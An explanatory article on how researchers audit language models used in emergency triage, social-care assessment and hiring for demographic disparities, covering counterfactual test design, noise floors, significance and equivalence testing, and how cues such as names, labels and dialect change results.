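# Demographic disparities in language models used for assessment and triage

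## What are these models asked to decide, and what counts as a disparity?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Hospitals, councils and employers have begun to use these models to help decide how soon a patient sees a doctor, how much help an older person gets at home, and which applicants get an interview. A disparity is a measured difference in a model's output between groups, such as men and women or Black and white patients, whether or not that difference is justified or lawful.

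Researchers usually look for disparities by giving a model the same case twice, changing only the detail that reveals the person's group, and comparing the replies. Their results differ. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, reviewed 24 studies and found that 22 reported bias, but warned that studies with negative results are published less often.

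In many of these systems, a person makes the final decision. Stockport Council's *AI and automated tools*, a notice to residents of an English town, states that an authorised officer checks the information and makes the final decision whenever an automated process helps. The model can still affect that decision, because the officer may start from its output. Decision support therefore means any model output that informs a decision about a person, whether or not a human makes the final choice.

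### What goes in and what comes out

Triage is the sorting of patients by urgency when they arrive at an emergency department. In the United States 94% of these departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023). The scale runs from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5. A nurse works through four questions in order:

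- A. Does the patient need an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing? If so, the patient is level 1.
- B. Is this a high-risk situation, or is the patient confused, in severe pain or in severe distress? If so, level 2.
- C. How many types of resource will the patient need? Blood tests, scans, intravenous fluids and specialist consultations count; oral medicines, crutches and repeat prescriptions do not. Two or more types make level 3, one makes level 4, none makes level 5.
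- D. Are the vital signs in the danger zone? For an adult that means a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or oxygen saturation under 92%. If so, the nurse considers a more urgent level.

The questions call for judgement, and nurses often get them wrong. The Emergency Nurses Association cites studies in which nurses' accuracy was 59% overall, and other research in which it was about 43% for question B. A model that disagrees with a nurse is therefore not necessarily wrong.

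A triage model works from the information a nurse has in the first few minutes. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, gave models records with vital signs, a pain score and the patient's complaint in free text, and had them return a level from 1 to 5. Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, tested 16 models that instead assign a probability to each triage category, reasoning that free-text advice varies too much to evaluate easily. The best model triaged 72.1% of 233 synthetic cases correctly. There is much less evidence on whether such tools serve groups equally. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies of triage technology and described the equity findings as projections based on assumptions rather than observed outcomes.

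In care-needs assessment, the model often returns prose. English social workers write a "pen portrait" of an older person's needs, and *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used models to summarise 617 of these from one London council, each in a male and a female version. In one pair, the female version described Mrs Smith, an 87-year-old white British woman who could not move around her one-bedroom flat unaided, and the male version described Mr Smith in the same flat with the same difficulty. A care manager who reads such a summary has to decide how quickly to act, although the summary itself contains no decision.

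Care providers already use generative AI to write care plans and assessments, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026), which requires a member of staff to review each plan. The time savings are large enough to make wider use likely. The department's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) describes a pilot at Swindon council in which an AI tool cut the time for writing up an assessment from four hours to an hour and a half.

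In applicant screening, a recruiter gives the model an advert for an office administrator and a résumé that shows eight years of clerical work. The model returns a score, perhaps 7 out of 10, with a line of reasons, and the recruiter phones the highest-scoring applicants. Models can also influence decisions after the shortlist, such as starting pay. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) describes a test in which models recommended lower starting salaries for non-White users than for White users with the same qualifications.

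Some screening is not done by employers. The UK's Disclosure and Barring Service keeps the lists of people barred from working with children or vulnerable adults. Illingworth (2026) reports in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* that the service's caseworkers now receive an AI-written summary with each referral. The service handles about 1,200 cases a month this way and has published no accuracy figure.

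### One note in two versions

Take an invented triage note:

> 58-year-old Black woman. Tight chest and nausea for two hours, pain 6 out of 10. Heart rate 96, breathing rate 18, oxygen saturation 97%. Takes tablets for high blood pressure.

The second version replaces "Black" with "white" and changes nothing else. Researchers call this a counterfactual pair, meaning two inputs that are identical except for the cue, the detail that signals a person's group. The cue here is a stated label, and in other tests it is a name, a dialect or a line of personal history.

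Chest pain that might come from the heart is a standard high-risk situation under question B, so both women should be level 2. Suppose the model returns level 2 for the white woman and level 3 for the Black woman. This could happen if it answered no to question B for the Black woman and moved on to question C, where blood tests and an electrocardiogram count as two types of resource and put her at level 3. Her vital signs are all within limits, so question D would not correct the error. This is a disparity in the recommendation, and she may wait longer while having a heart attack.

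Now suppose both women get level 2. The reply about the white woman mentions her blood pressure and advises an immediate electrocardiogram, while the reply about the Black woman leaves both out. The levels match, but the quality of the answers differs. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Kornblith (2025) scored quality by counting inaccuracies, invented information and omissions. GPT-4, now an old model, left clinically relevant information out of 47% of its summaries. When errors are that common, one group can easily get more than its share without anyone noticing.

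Replies can differ in tone even when they give the same level and the same facts. If one reply says a patient "reports" a tight chest and another says she "insists" she has one, a nurse may take the patient less seriously after reading the second.

Disparities in real output often involve both quality and tone. In Rickman's study, Google's Gemma model summarised male and female versions of one record. It described Mr Smith as living alone with a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility. Mrs Smith also lived alone, but "she is independent and able to maintain her personal care". The summaries differ partly through omission and partly through phrasing, and either could lead a care manager to think that Mrs Smith needs less help. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences on the same set of records, so the disparity came from the particular model, not the task.

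Two replies to the same note will rarely match word for word, so requiring identical wording would be unreasonable. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) sets a looser standard for open-ended text, under which replies to the two versions of a note should show similar behaviour in whatever matters for the task. Deciding what matters is hard. For example, a tester who compares only triage levels will not notice that one reply omits an electrocardiogram.

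### Identical cases and real groups

A counterfactual pair isolates the effect of the cue, while averages for real groups mix that effect with everything else that differs between the groups, such as illnesses, incomes and earlier staff notes. The Emergency Nurses Association cites research in which Black patients at US veterans' hospitals received less urgent ESI levels than white patients. That gap could arise because nurses rated the same symptoms differently or because the patients came in with different symptoms.

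A model can produce unequal averages while passing every pair test. Omar and colleagues describe a study that found little bias in ClinicalBERT, an older model for medical notes. When researchers used it to extract seizure patients' outcomes from real records, the outcomes were still worse for patients with public insurance and those from poorer zip codes. Most likely, the inequality was already in the patients' lives or in their records, and the model reproduced it.

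Equal rates can also hide a disparity. Suppose 40 of 100 Black patients and 30 of 100 white patients belong at level 2. The model puts all 30 of those white patients there, but only 30 of the 40 Black patients. The other ten would have reached level 2 if their notes had read "white". Each group now has 30% of its patients at level 2, so a hospital that monitors only averages would see no disparity, even though ten Black patients wait too long.

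A demographic label can also change individual decisions without changing a group's average, because changes that help some patients in the group can offset changes that hurt others. The flip rate counts changes in both directions. It is the proportion of counterfactual pairs in which the model's decision changes. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) put six different demographic prefixes in front of medical vignettes and compared each answer with the answer to the unlabelled vignette. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons, a flip rate of 20.3%.

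### Protected characteristics, proxies and overlapping groups

A protected characteristic is a ground, such as race or sex, on which a given law forbids discrimination. The list varies by law, and only some laws include veteran status.

A proxy is a detail, such as neighbourhood or insurance type, that is not itself a protected characteristic but is statistically linked to one. If "Black" were deleted from the invented note, a racial disparity could remain if the file also held a zip code and the words "public insurance". A model can respond to those details, and if they are more common among Black patients, it will affect those patients more often.

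Testing one characteristic at a time can hide what happens to intersectional groups, which combine characteristics, such as Black women. Lee and colleagues made 12 versions of each patient, crossing two sexes with six racial groups. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, rated women on average about 0.16 of a level more urgent than men, but the difference was 0.05 among white patients and 0.23 among Black patients. The model gave Black women more urgent levels, the opposite of the undertriage that the nursing literature reports for minority patients.

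Two terms in US discrimination law match these distinctions fairly closely. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The nearest European terms are direct and indirect discrimination, respectively. A changed answer within a counterfactual pair is mainly relevant to disparate treatment, and a gap between real groups is mainly relevant to disparate impact, though courts require more than either finding.

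### Where the method came from

Social scientists developed the correspondence audit by studying employers. In these audits, researchers send out matched applications or cases that differ only in a demographic cue and compare the responses. British researchers were running such tests by 1970, although some early ones did not fully match the applicants' skills. American researchers also sent pairs of trained actors to job interviews. But two people never match in everything an employer might notice, the actors knew the purpose of the study, and the cost kept the number of pairs small.

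The best-known correspondence audit avoided all three problems by using written applications. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper adverts in Boston and Chicago. They sent most employers two stronger résumés and two weaker ones, and randomly gave one of each pair a distinctively African-American name. They picked the names from Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in Chicago which race each name suggested and dropped those without a clear association.

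Résumés with white names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with African-American names. The white rate is about 50% higher, an advantage equivalent to about eight extra years of experience. Stronger résumés widened the gap, raising the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for African-American names. The study also varied applicants' addresses at random and found that addresses in wealthier or whiter neighbourhoods brought more callbacks, so address acted as a proxy.

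Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that they measured only callbacks and could not observe job offers or wages. They also noted that a name only suggests race, so some employers may have missed the signal, and that many African-Americans have names that don't signal race at all. They checked whether employers might have inferred social class from the names and found little evidence of it. The same doubts apply to tests of language models that use names as cues.

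Models are easier to audit than employers in one respect. An employer would probably become suspicious on receiving the same résumé under two names, so Bertrand and Mullainathan had to compare averages over thousands of different résumés. A tester can give a model twelve versions of the same note, so each patient serves as their own comparison. But a model may also give different answers to the same prompt, and the tester needs to know how often this happens, called the noise floor, to interpret a flip rate.

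## How is a disparity measured?

Running the same cases under different demographic cues is easy to automate, but it is harder to tell whether the answers differ by more than they would by chance.

### The steps of an audit

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested whether 17 models rated pain or recommended opioids differently depending on the patient's race and sex. They used six acute-pain cases they drafted with a language model and 50 cases a clinician wrote for Q-Pain, a public dataset.

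Cases must leave the model something to judge. In a pilot, each case stated the patient's own pain score, and two of the four models copied that number in every reply. No cue could have changed those models' answers, so Young and Matthews removed the score.

They then gave each case eight identities, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, and indicated the identity either with a label ("a 38-year-old Black woman") or with only a name. Each group needs several names, because a single name can have its own associations. On a scale from 0 to 10, Google's Gemma 3 rated the pain of the other groups 0.13 points higher than that of "Greg Baker", but only 0.01 points higher than that of "Todd Walsh". If "Greg Baker" had been the only name used for white men, the effect of that name could have been mistaken for a racial difference.

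The auditor must also spread the cues evenly across the cases. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models on hiring, lending and triage, and found that one of their own side tests broke this rule. Black names appeared on weaker job applications, which produced an apparent penalty of 0.32 points on a five-point scale. The penalty shrank to 0.01 when they compared names on the same applications.

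Everything else in the prompt stays fixed. For their own six cases, Young and Matthews told each model to act as an emergency physician and to reply in JSON, a format programs can read, with a pain rating, one of four classes of painkiller and a one-sentence reason. A script then extracted the decision. Some replies do not fit the format, and dropping them would bias the result if one group had more of them. In this audit, 70 of 58,080 replies were unusable, with no detectable pattern by identity.

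A model picks each word at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the possible words, so the same prompt can produce different replies. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a word other than the most probable one. Young and Matthews sent each prompt several times with different seeds, the numbers that start the random draws. For each case and seed, they subtracted the white man's result from each other patient's result, then averaged the differences.

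Finally, the auditor corrects for multiple comparisons. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, a test raises a false alarm up to one time in twenty, so an audit with 1,386 comparisons like this one can produce dozens. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. The Holm procedure is a less strict version, and false-discovery-rate methods limit the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings.

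Whether a disparity is statistically significant can depend on which tests the auditor groups together when correcting for multiple comparisons. Young and Matthews had 25 comparisons with p-values below 0.05. When they applied Holm's correction to the seven comparisons within each model setting and outcome, six remained significant, and in all six a Black patient got a higher pain rating or more opioids than the white man. When they controlled the false discovery rate across all 1,386 comparisons, none remained significant. Either grouping is defensible, so an auditor should commit to one before seeing the data. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with 36 planned comparisons, none of which remained significant after correction.

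### Scores from probabilities

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for audits of this kind. The researchers, working at Anthropic, had a language model write 96 decision templates, then removed the flawed ones by hand, leaving 70. The decisions ranged from job offers and mortgages to parole, organ transplants and whether to go on a date. In every template, a yes benefits the person being considered.

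Filling each template with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races produced 9,450 prompts. A second set signalled race and gender through names. Human raters gave the questions an average quality score of 4.76 out of 5. However, *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes several problems with the validity of the prompts and rebuilds the templates before using them.

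Tamkin and colleagues measured the probabilities that the model's next word would be "yes" or "no", rather than sampling answers, and rescaled the two to add up to 1. They then converted the probability of yes, p, into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 0.5 gives log-odds of 0, 0.73 gives about 1, and 0.95 gives about 2.9. They preferred this scale because probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, so an applicant who already has a 95% chance of a yes can gain at most five percentage points, however strongly the model favours her.

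To get one score per group, they fitted a mixed-effects regression:

y = Xβ + Zu + ε

- y is the list of log-odds, one for each prompt.
- X is a table with a row for each prompt, recording the person's age, gender and race.
- β holds the average effect of each of those characteristics across all the decisions. These are the "fixed" effects.
- Z is a table recording which of the 70 decisions each prompt asks about, alone and in combination with each characteristic.
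- u holds the adjustments for each decision, the "random" effects. The model may say yes less often to parole than to refunds, and race may matter more for visas than for loans.
- ε is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

The discrimination score for a group is its coefficient in β. The comparison person is a white man aged 60, so a score of 0 means that the group does as well as he does on average. If he has a 50% chance of a yes, a score of +1.0 corresponds to a 73% chance for the other group. Tamkin and colleagues got very similar estimates when they averaged the log-odds differences within each template instead of fitting the regression.

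The researchers ran the audit on Claude 2.0, Anthropic's model at the time. Women, non-binary people and all the non-white groups had positive scores, the opposite of what Bertrand and Mullainathan had found among employers, while people over 60 had negative scores. The race and gender effects were smaller when only a name indicated the group, and the effect for Black people was no longer significant. The pattern held when the researchers rewrote the prompts in other styles, but the disparities shrank when they added instructions against discrimination.

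### One hundred pairs

Suppose an auditor runs 100 triage notes through a model, each once under label A and once under label B.

| | Urgent under B | Not urgent under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent under A | 47 | 15 | 62 |
| Not urgent under A | 8 | 30 | 38 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The model marks 62 cases urgent under A and 55 under B, a gap of 7 percentage points. It changes its decision in 15 + 8 = 23 pairs, a flip rate of 23%. The log-odds of an urgent decision are ln(62/38) = 0.49 under A and ln(55/45) = 0.20 under B, a difference of about 0.29. This difference is calculated from the totals. Tamkin and colleagues compared log-odds within each decision, so their scores can differ in size from this one.

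McNemar's test checks whether the gap could be due to chance. It excludes the 77 pairs in which the model gave the same decision twice. If the label makes no difference, each of the 23 flips is equally likely to go either way. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two kinds of flip divided by their sum, (15 − 8)² / (15 + 8) = 49/23, or about 2.13. This gives a p-value of about 0.14, so chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in seven. An exact binomial calculation, which is safer with so few flips, gives about 0.21. For the p-value to fall below 0.05, the flips would have had to split at least 17 to 6.

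Real audits can detect much smaller gaps. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied McNemar's test to résumé screening by 14 models. The models released since 2024 each produced between 547 and 3,643 flips. With that much data, gaps of only 0.37 and 0.40 percentage points in two models were significant at the 5% level, although neither remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for 14 models.

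### Subtracting the noise

Now suppose the model's noise floor is 20%, meaning that 20% of its decisions flip when the auditor reruns the notes unchanged. Only 3 points of the 23% flip rate could then be due to the label. In a sample of 100 pairs, chance moves a flip rate by about 4 points in either direction, so the label may have no effect.

That does not show that the label has no effect. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) proved in *Instability Floors* that, for a yes-or-no decision, the expected flip rate equals the noise floor, averaged over the two labels, plus the square of the label's effect on the probability of a yes. A small effect therefore barely changes the flip rate. If label B lowered every patient's chance of an urgent decision by 7 points, the flip rate would rise from a noise floor of 20% to only about 20.5%, because 0.07² is about 0.005. A patient whose chance of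 an urgent decision is 50% under A and 40% under B will get different results half the time, exactly as often as if both chances were 50%.

If the 3-point excess were real, the typical effect on a patient would be the square root of 0.03, or about 17 points. The average gap is only 7 points, so the label would have to affect some patients much more than others, perhaps in opposite directions.

A flip rate is therefore a poor test for a disparity. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend McNemar's test, which uses the direction of the flips and needs no separate estimate of the noise. They simulated audits in which a label raised every patient's probability by 10 points. The test detected this in 44% of simulated audits with 100 cases and in 94% of those with 300. When the label raised the probability for half the patients and lowered it for the rest, the test detected the effect no more often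 than it would raise a false alarm, even with 300 cases. To find effects that cancel out, an auditor has to run each case many times under each label.

Bellibatlu and colleagues also measured the floor for a clinical agent, a model that works through triage, tests, prescribing and paperwork in sequence. They ran 16 cases ten times each without changing anything and compared every pair of runs. The agent's decision differed in 8.7% of pairs. The figure was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for urging caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither a model's size nor its maker predicted its floor. The 20.3% flip rate that Purkayastha and colleagues reported for demographic prefixes would be remarkable for a model with a floor of 2.5%, but not for one with a floor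 of 23.7%.

Setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks the most probable word, does not always eliminate the noise. It did so in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, but a model they accessed through an outside company's servers still gave different answers on repeated runs in 2.3% of comparisons. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an earlier triage audit by Young and Matthews, put the noise floor at temperature 0 at about 0.4%. That estimate rests on two flips, measured on a different service from the one used for the audit's main Gemini run.

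Some of the remaining noise comes from hardware. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compares two graphics cards running the same model with less precise arithmetic. Some decisions flipped on each card, but only 38% of those that flipped on either card flipped on both. None of the audit's group-level verdicts changed, so the effect mattered mainly to the individuals whose decisions flipped.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because it changes the behaviour under test. A model that would otherwise answer "urgent" 51% of the time always does so at temperature 0, and a demographic label that lowers the chance to 49% flips the decision every time. An audit should use the same temperature as the hospital or employer. To reduce noise, Miller suggests averaging several answers to each question or reading the probabilities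 directly, as Tamkin and colleagues did.

Swapping "man" for "woman" also changes a prompt's wording, and models react to wording, so rerunning the same prompt does not capture all the irrelevant variation. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. It changed 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. In a separate test of gender and writing style on two Llama models, 14 of 24 effects exceeded the noise from rerunning, but 12 of those 14 were indistinguishable from the effect of a paraphrase.

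Yang and colleagues then reran the 70 decisions from Tamkin and colleagues on the Llama models. In the larger model, the label "Black" raised the log-odds of a yes by 1.00 on average. But none of the 14 demographic contrasts had an effect significantly different from that of a paraphrase that changed as many words.

This is weaker evidence against the original finding than it seems, because the models are different and the tests compared the size of the changes but not their direction. A paraphrase should raise some answers and lower others. A label that shifts most answers the same way creates a disparity even if each shift is no larger. For example, when Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether the subjects of short biographies were professors or nurses, changing the subject from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, but the flip rate was only 0.7 points higher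 than for a paraphrase.

### How small a difference could the test find?

When an audit finds no disparity, readers need to know how small a disparity it could have detected. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a test of a given size would reliably detect, usually meaning 80% of the time. Young and Matthews calculate it as 2.80 × s / √n, where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences and n is the number of pairs. The 2.80 combines the 5% significance threshold with the 80% chance of detection.

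In the worked example, s is about 0.47 and n is 100, so the minimum detectable effect is about 13 percentage points. The audit would usually have missed a real gap of 7 points. The auditor would need about 360 cases to detect a gap of that size reliably.

An auditor who wants to show that groups get equal treatment needs an equivalence test. She chooses a margin, the largest difference she considers negligible, and checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that margin in either direction. In the example, the interval runs from about −1 to 15 points, so the test fails even with a generous margin of 10 points. The 100 pairs therefore don't establish whether there is a disparity.

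Vohra and Ravikiran had this problem when they asked models to rank job applicants. They set a margin of 0.067 rank positions, the largest ranking disparity in an earlier study, but their first sample could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.251. After adding 12,000 ranked applications, they could rule out a penalty for Black applicants larger than 0.052 positions. Their results for lending and triage rankings were still too imprecise to rule out a disparity the size of the margin.

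The method was also tested on triage rankings with planted disparities. It estimated a planted difference of 0.50 standard deviations at 0.48 and one of 0.10 at 0.08, but the second estimate was uncertain enough to be compatible with zero. The method works for large disparities but is much less reliable for the small ones that researchers now argue about.

Statistics cannot determine how large the margin should be. Young and Matthews allowed one point on the ten-point pain scale, about half the change that patients notice as important, and every difference in their second, larger study fell within it. They call this margin generous, but 237 of the 238 differences on the Q-Pain cases also fell within a quarter of a point. For opioids they allowed 10 percentage points, and 9 of 238 differences in how often the model offered an opioid could not be shown to fall within that margin. A hospital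 might reasonably object that this margin is too wide, since it amounts to one patient in ten.

The unit of analysis in all these calculations is the case. An auditor who asks about one patient a thousand times gets a less noisy estimate of how the model treats that patient, but learns almost nothing about how it treats others. Miller found that treating related questions as independent can make a standard error three times too small, so that ordinary variation is mistaken for a real difference.

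Six cases are too few for an audit like that of Young and Matthews. Their test takes the average difference for each case and considers every possible combination of positive and negative signs. Six cases allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and the two most extreme are all positive and all negative. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/64, or 0.031, which is not significant after correction for seven comparisons. Each model gave up to 720 replies on those six cases, but more replies would not have lowered that minimum. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests, but their hiring, lending and triage tests each rest on 12 basic profiles.

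## Can the design of a test create or hide a disparity?

An auditor has to decide how to signal a person's group, whether to ask for a score or a ranking, in what order to list the candidates, and how obvious to make the comparison. Any of these choices can change the result, even if the model and the statistics stay the same.

### Labels, names and dialects

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with 14.8 million prompts. In each prompt, a user asked whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what starting salary to request, or whether an employer was breaking the law. The right answer never depended on race or gender. The researchers signalled that a user was Black or white with a stated label, a first name, or an earlier conversation with a real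 person from that group. As a fourth cue, they translated the question into African American English and compared the model's answers to the translated and standard English versions.

The direction of the measured gap depended on which cue indicated the user's race or gender. For each of the nine combinations of model and task, the researchers divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for white users. In eight of the nine, at least two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. An auditor using a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the gap 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. Names and earlier conversations mostly gave ratios close to 1, so some of these disagreements probably involve very small gaps. Dialect differed from the majority most often, in six of the nine combinations.

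Models often fail to register a demographic cue. When asked to guess each user's race, Llama 3.1 and GPT-5.2 identified Black users from a label more than 99% of the time. From a name, Llama 3.1 did so 5% to 11% of the time and GPT-5.2 did so 9% to 36% of the time, depending on the source of the names. The models' answers followed their guesses more closely than they followed the cues. GPT-5.2 recommended salaries about $1,239 higher when it guessed that a user was Black than when it guessed that the user was white, and the cue had no significant additional effect. A test that uses names may therefore find a gap close to zero because it averages a real effect with many cases in which the model did not register race.

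This would explain why Tamkin and colleagues measured smaller effects with names than with labels. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) also found that stated gender and background affected decisions more than names did. But labels do not always produce a disparity. Young and Matthews used both labels and names in their pain audit, and neither produced a difference that remained significant after correction across all their tests.

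Dialect also changes the grammar, vocabulary and reading level of a request. OLMo 2, the other small model, never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet it had the largest dialect disparities of the three models. It was apparently responding to the wording itself. Dialect then acts as a proxy for race, and Black users who write in that dialect get different answers without the model inferring their race.

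Combining several cues in a test makes a gap harder to interpret. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave each résumé a male or female name, title and pronouns, and added gendered descriptions such as "decisive" or "empathetic". Five models estimated salaries 1% to 3% higher for the male versions. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for a third to three fifths of that gap, and the descriptions for the rest.

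In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea that dialect can expose a prejudice that racial labels hide. They tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on tweets in African American English and their translations into standard English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". In imaginary trials where the text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1% of those who used standard English. For first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 22.8% of those who used standard English.

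When the researchers named the group, the adjectives that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated most strongly with African Americans were all positive, whereas the ones they associated with the dialect were all negative. Hofmann and colleagues attribute this to training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's replies and the developer trains it to produce the kind they prefer. Such training discourages open racism, but the datasets commonly used for it contained no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally.

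*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with two cues to race: names and dialect. All 19 rated people with Black names more hireable than people with white names, by an average of 3.1 percentage points. But they all rated writers of African American English less hireable than writers of standard English, by an average of 30.5 points. An auditor who tested only names would have concluded that these models slightly favour Black applicants.

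Törnberg's two experiments differed in their texts as well as their cues. The names appeared in short biographies, while the dialect appeared in 15 pairs of self-introductions. Fifteen pairs is a small sample, and an employer might justify giving some weight to formal writing for some jobs. Even so, a gap ten times as large and in the opposite direction is hard to attribute to the choice of texts.

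### Rating and ranking

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) asked 14 models to judge 600 requests for help with rent, medical bills or education costs, using names to signal race and gender. When the models rated one request at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. When the same models ranked several requests side by side, the significant advantage for Asian claimants became a significant penalty, and they placed 0.067 positions below white claimants. Hispanic claimants placed 0.044 positions below white claimants, but the confidence interval just included zero, and the difference for Black claimants was not significant.

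These effects are tiny compared with the effect of why a person needed help. When the models divided $10,000 among claimants, they gave an average of $469 more to people whose hardship had an outside cause, such as a layoff, than to people who had brought it on themselves, for example by quitting a job.

Ranking applicants could reveal a preference that rating them hides, because a model can give every applicant a 4 but usually cannot put every applicant first. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) found evidence for this using the same kind of paired tweets as Hofmann and colleagues. Three models rated the tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. Showing both versions of each tweet together generally widened the gap against African American English, and in DeepSeek-V3 the average effect size grew by about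 52%. Other versions of Llama did not consistently show the increase.

Whether stating the dialect reduces bias also depends on the test's format. When DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 rated tweets one at a time, stating the dialect reduced the bias, as Hofmann and colleagues would predict. In side-by-side comparisons, stating it made the bias worse in DeepSeek-V3 and in a small GPT-4 model.

### A retest in hiring, lending and triage

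If changing a test's format could reverse a disparity, that would explain many of the conflicts between earlier audits. Vohra and Ravikiran designed their audit to test whether Lukk's reversal occurs outside charity. They took 12 nameless profiles each for hiring, lending and triage from *AgentFairBench*, a public benchmark that Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) built for testing such decisions. They gave every profile each of the 40 names Lukk had used, five for each combination of four races and two sexes.

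The five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated one applicant from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about one applicant, or ranked four applicants with ties allowed. The 36 planned contrasts compared Black, Hispanic and Asian people with white people, and women with men, in each of these three formats and each domain. None was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

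Vohra and Ravikiran decided in advance that their main test would be whether Black job applicants did better under rating than under ranking. The applicants did 0.01 standard deviations better under rating, but the confidence interval ran from −0.15 to +0.17. That range includes a reversal as large as Lukk's, so this result is weak evidence by itself.

The ratings are more precise. The models rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher than white applicants in hiring, about half of Lukk's 0.09, and 0.045 points higher in lending. Each difference would have been significant as a single test, so a small preference for Black names in ratings remains plausible in those two domains. The triage difference was only 0.003 points. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the models shortlisted Black applicants 0.2 percentage points less often than white applicants, but the gap was not significant.

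Vohra and Ravikiran also ran Lukk's original charity requests through their five models. Black claimants again received higher ratings and Asian claimants again received lower rankings, but both confidence intervals included zero. As they suggest, the reversal may depend on something in the charity requests, but these results are too imprecise to show it. Their ranking task also allowed ties, unlike Lukk's, so part of the original reversal could come from forcing models to choose.

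### What the null result leaves open

Vohra and Ravikiran's audit could miss small disparities. When they planted disparities as a control, the audit measured one of 0.25 standard deviations as 0.19, but could not distinguish those of 0.10 or less from zero. In hiring, the extra rankings ruled out a penalty for Black applicants as large as the one Lukk found for Asian claimants. In lending and triage, the smallest ranking differences the audit could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, respectively. In triage, it could have missed a penalty two or three times the size of the one Lukk found.

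Names were the only cue, and Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure how often the models inferred race from them. The results for GPT-5.2 suggest that the models may often have failed to do so. The audit therefore provides little evidence about how models would treat a patient whose race is stated in the notes or an applicant who writes in a dialect.

The number of profiles also affects whether a test detects a disparity. Morla and colleagues tested four models on their own benchmark. With 24 hiring profiles, they found four group differences that remained significant after correction, but none of those four was significant with the original 12 profiles. No difference remained significant after correction in lending or triage, which still had only 12 profiles. In all four hiring differences, white men's names scored lowest, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. These results fit the small rating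 advantage for Black applicants that Vohra and Ravikiran measured. But Morla and colleagues used only five names per group, so they could not separate the effect of a group from the effect of its particular names.

Nearly all of the disparity reported in their first draft came from comparing six numbers with two. For each profile, they divided the gap between the highest and lowest of six group scores by the difference between two identical runs, and they read the resulting ratio of about 2.4 as substantial disparity. However, the range of six random draws is on average 2.25 times as wide as the difference between two, because six draws give more chances for an extreme value.

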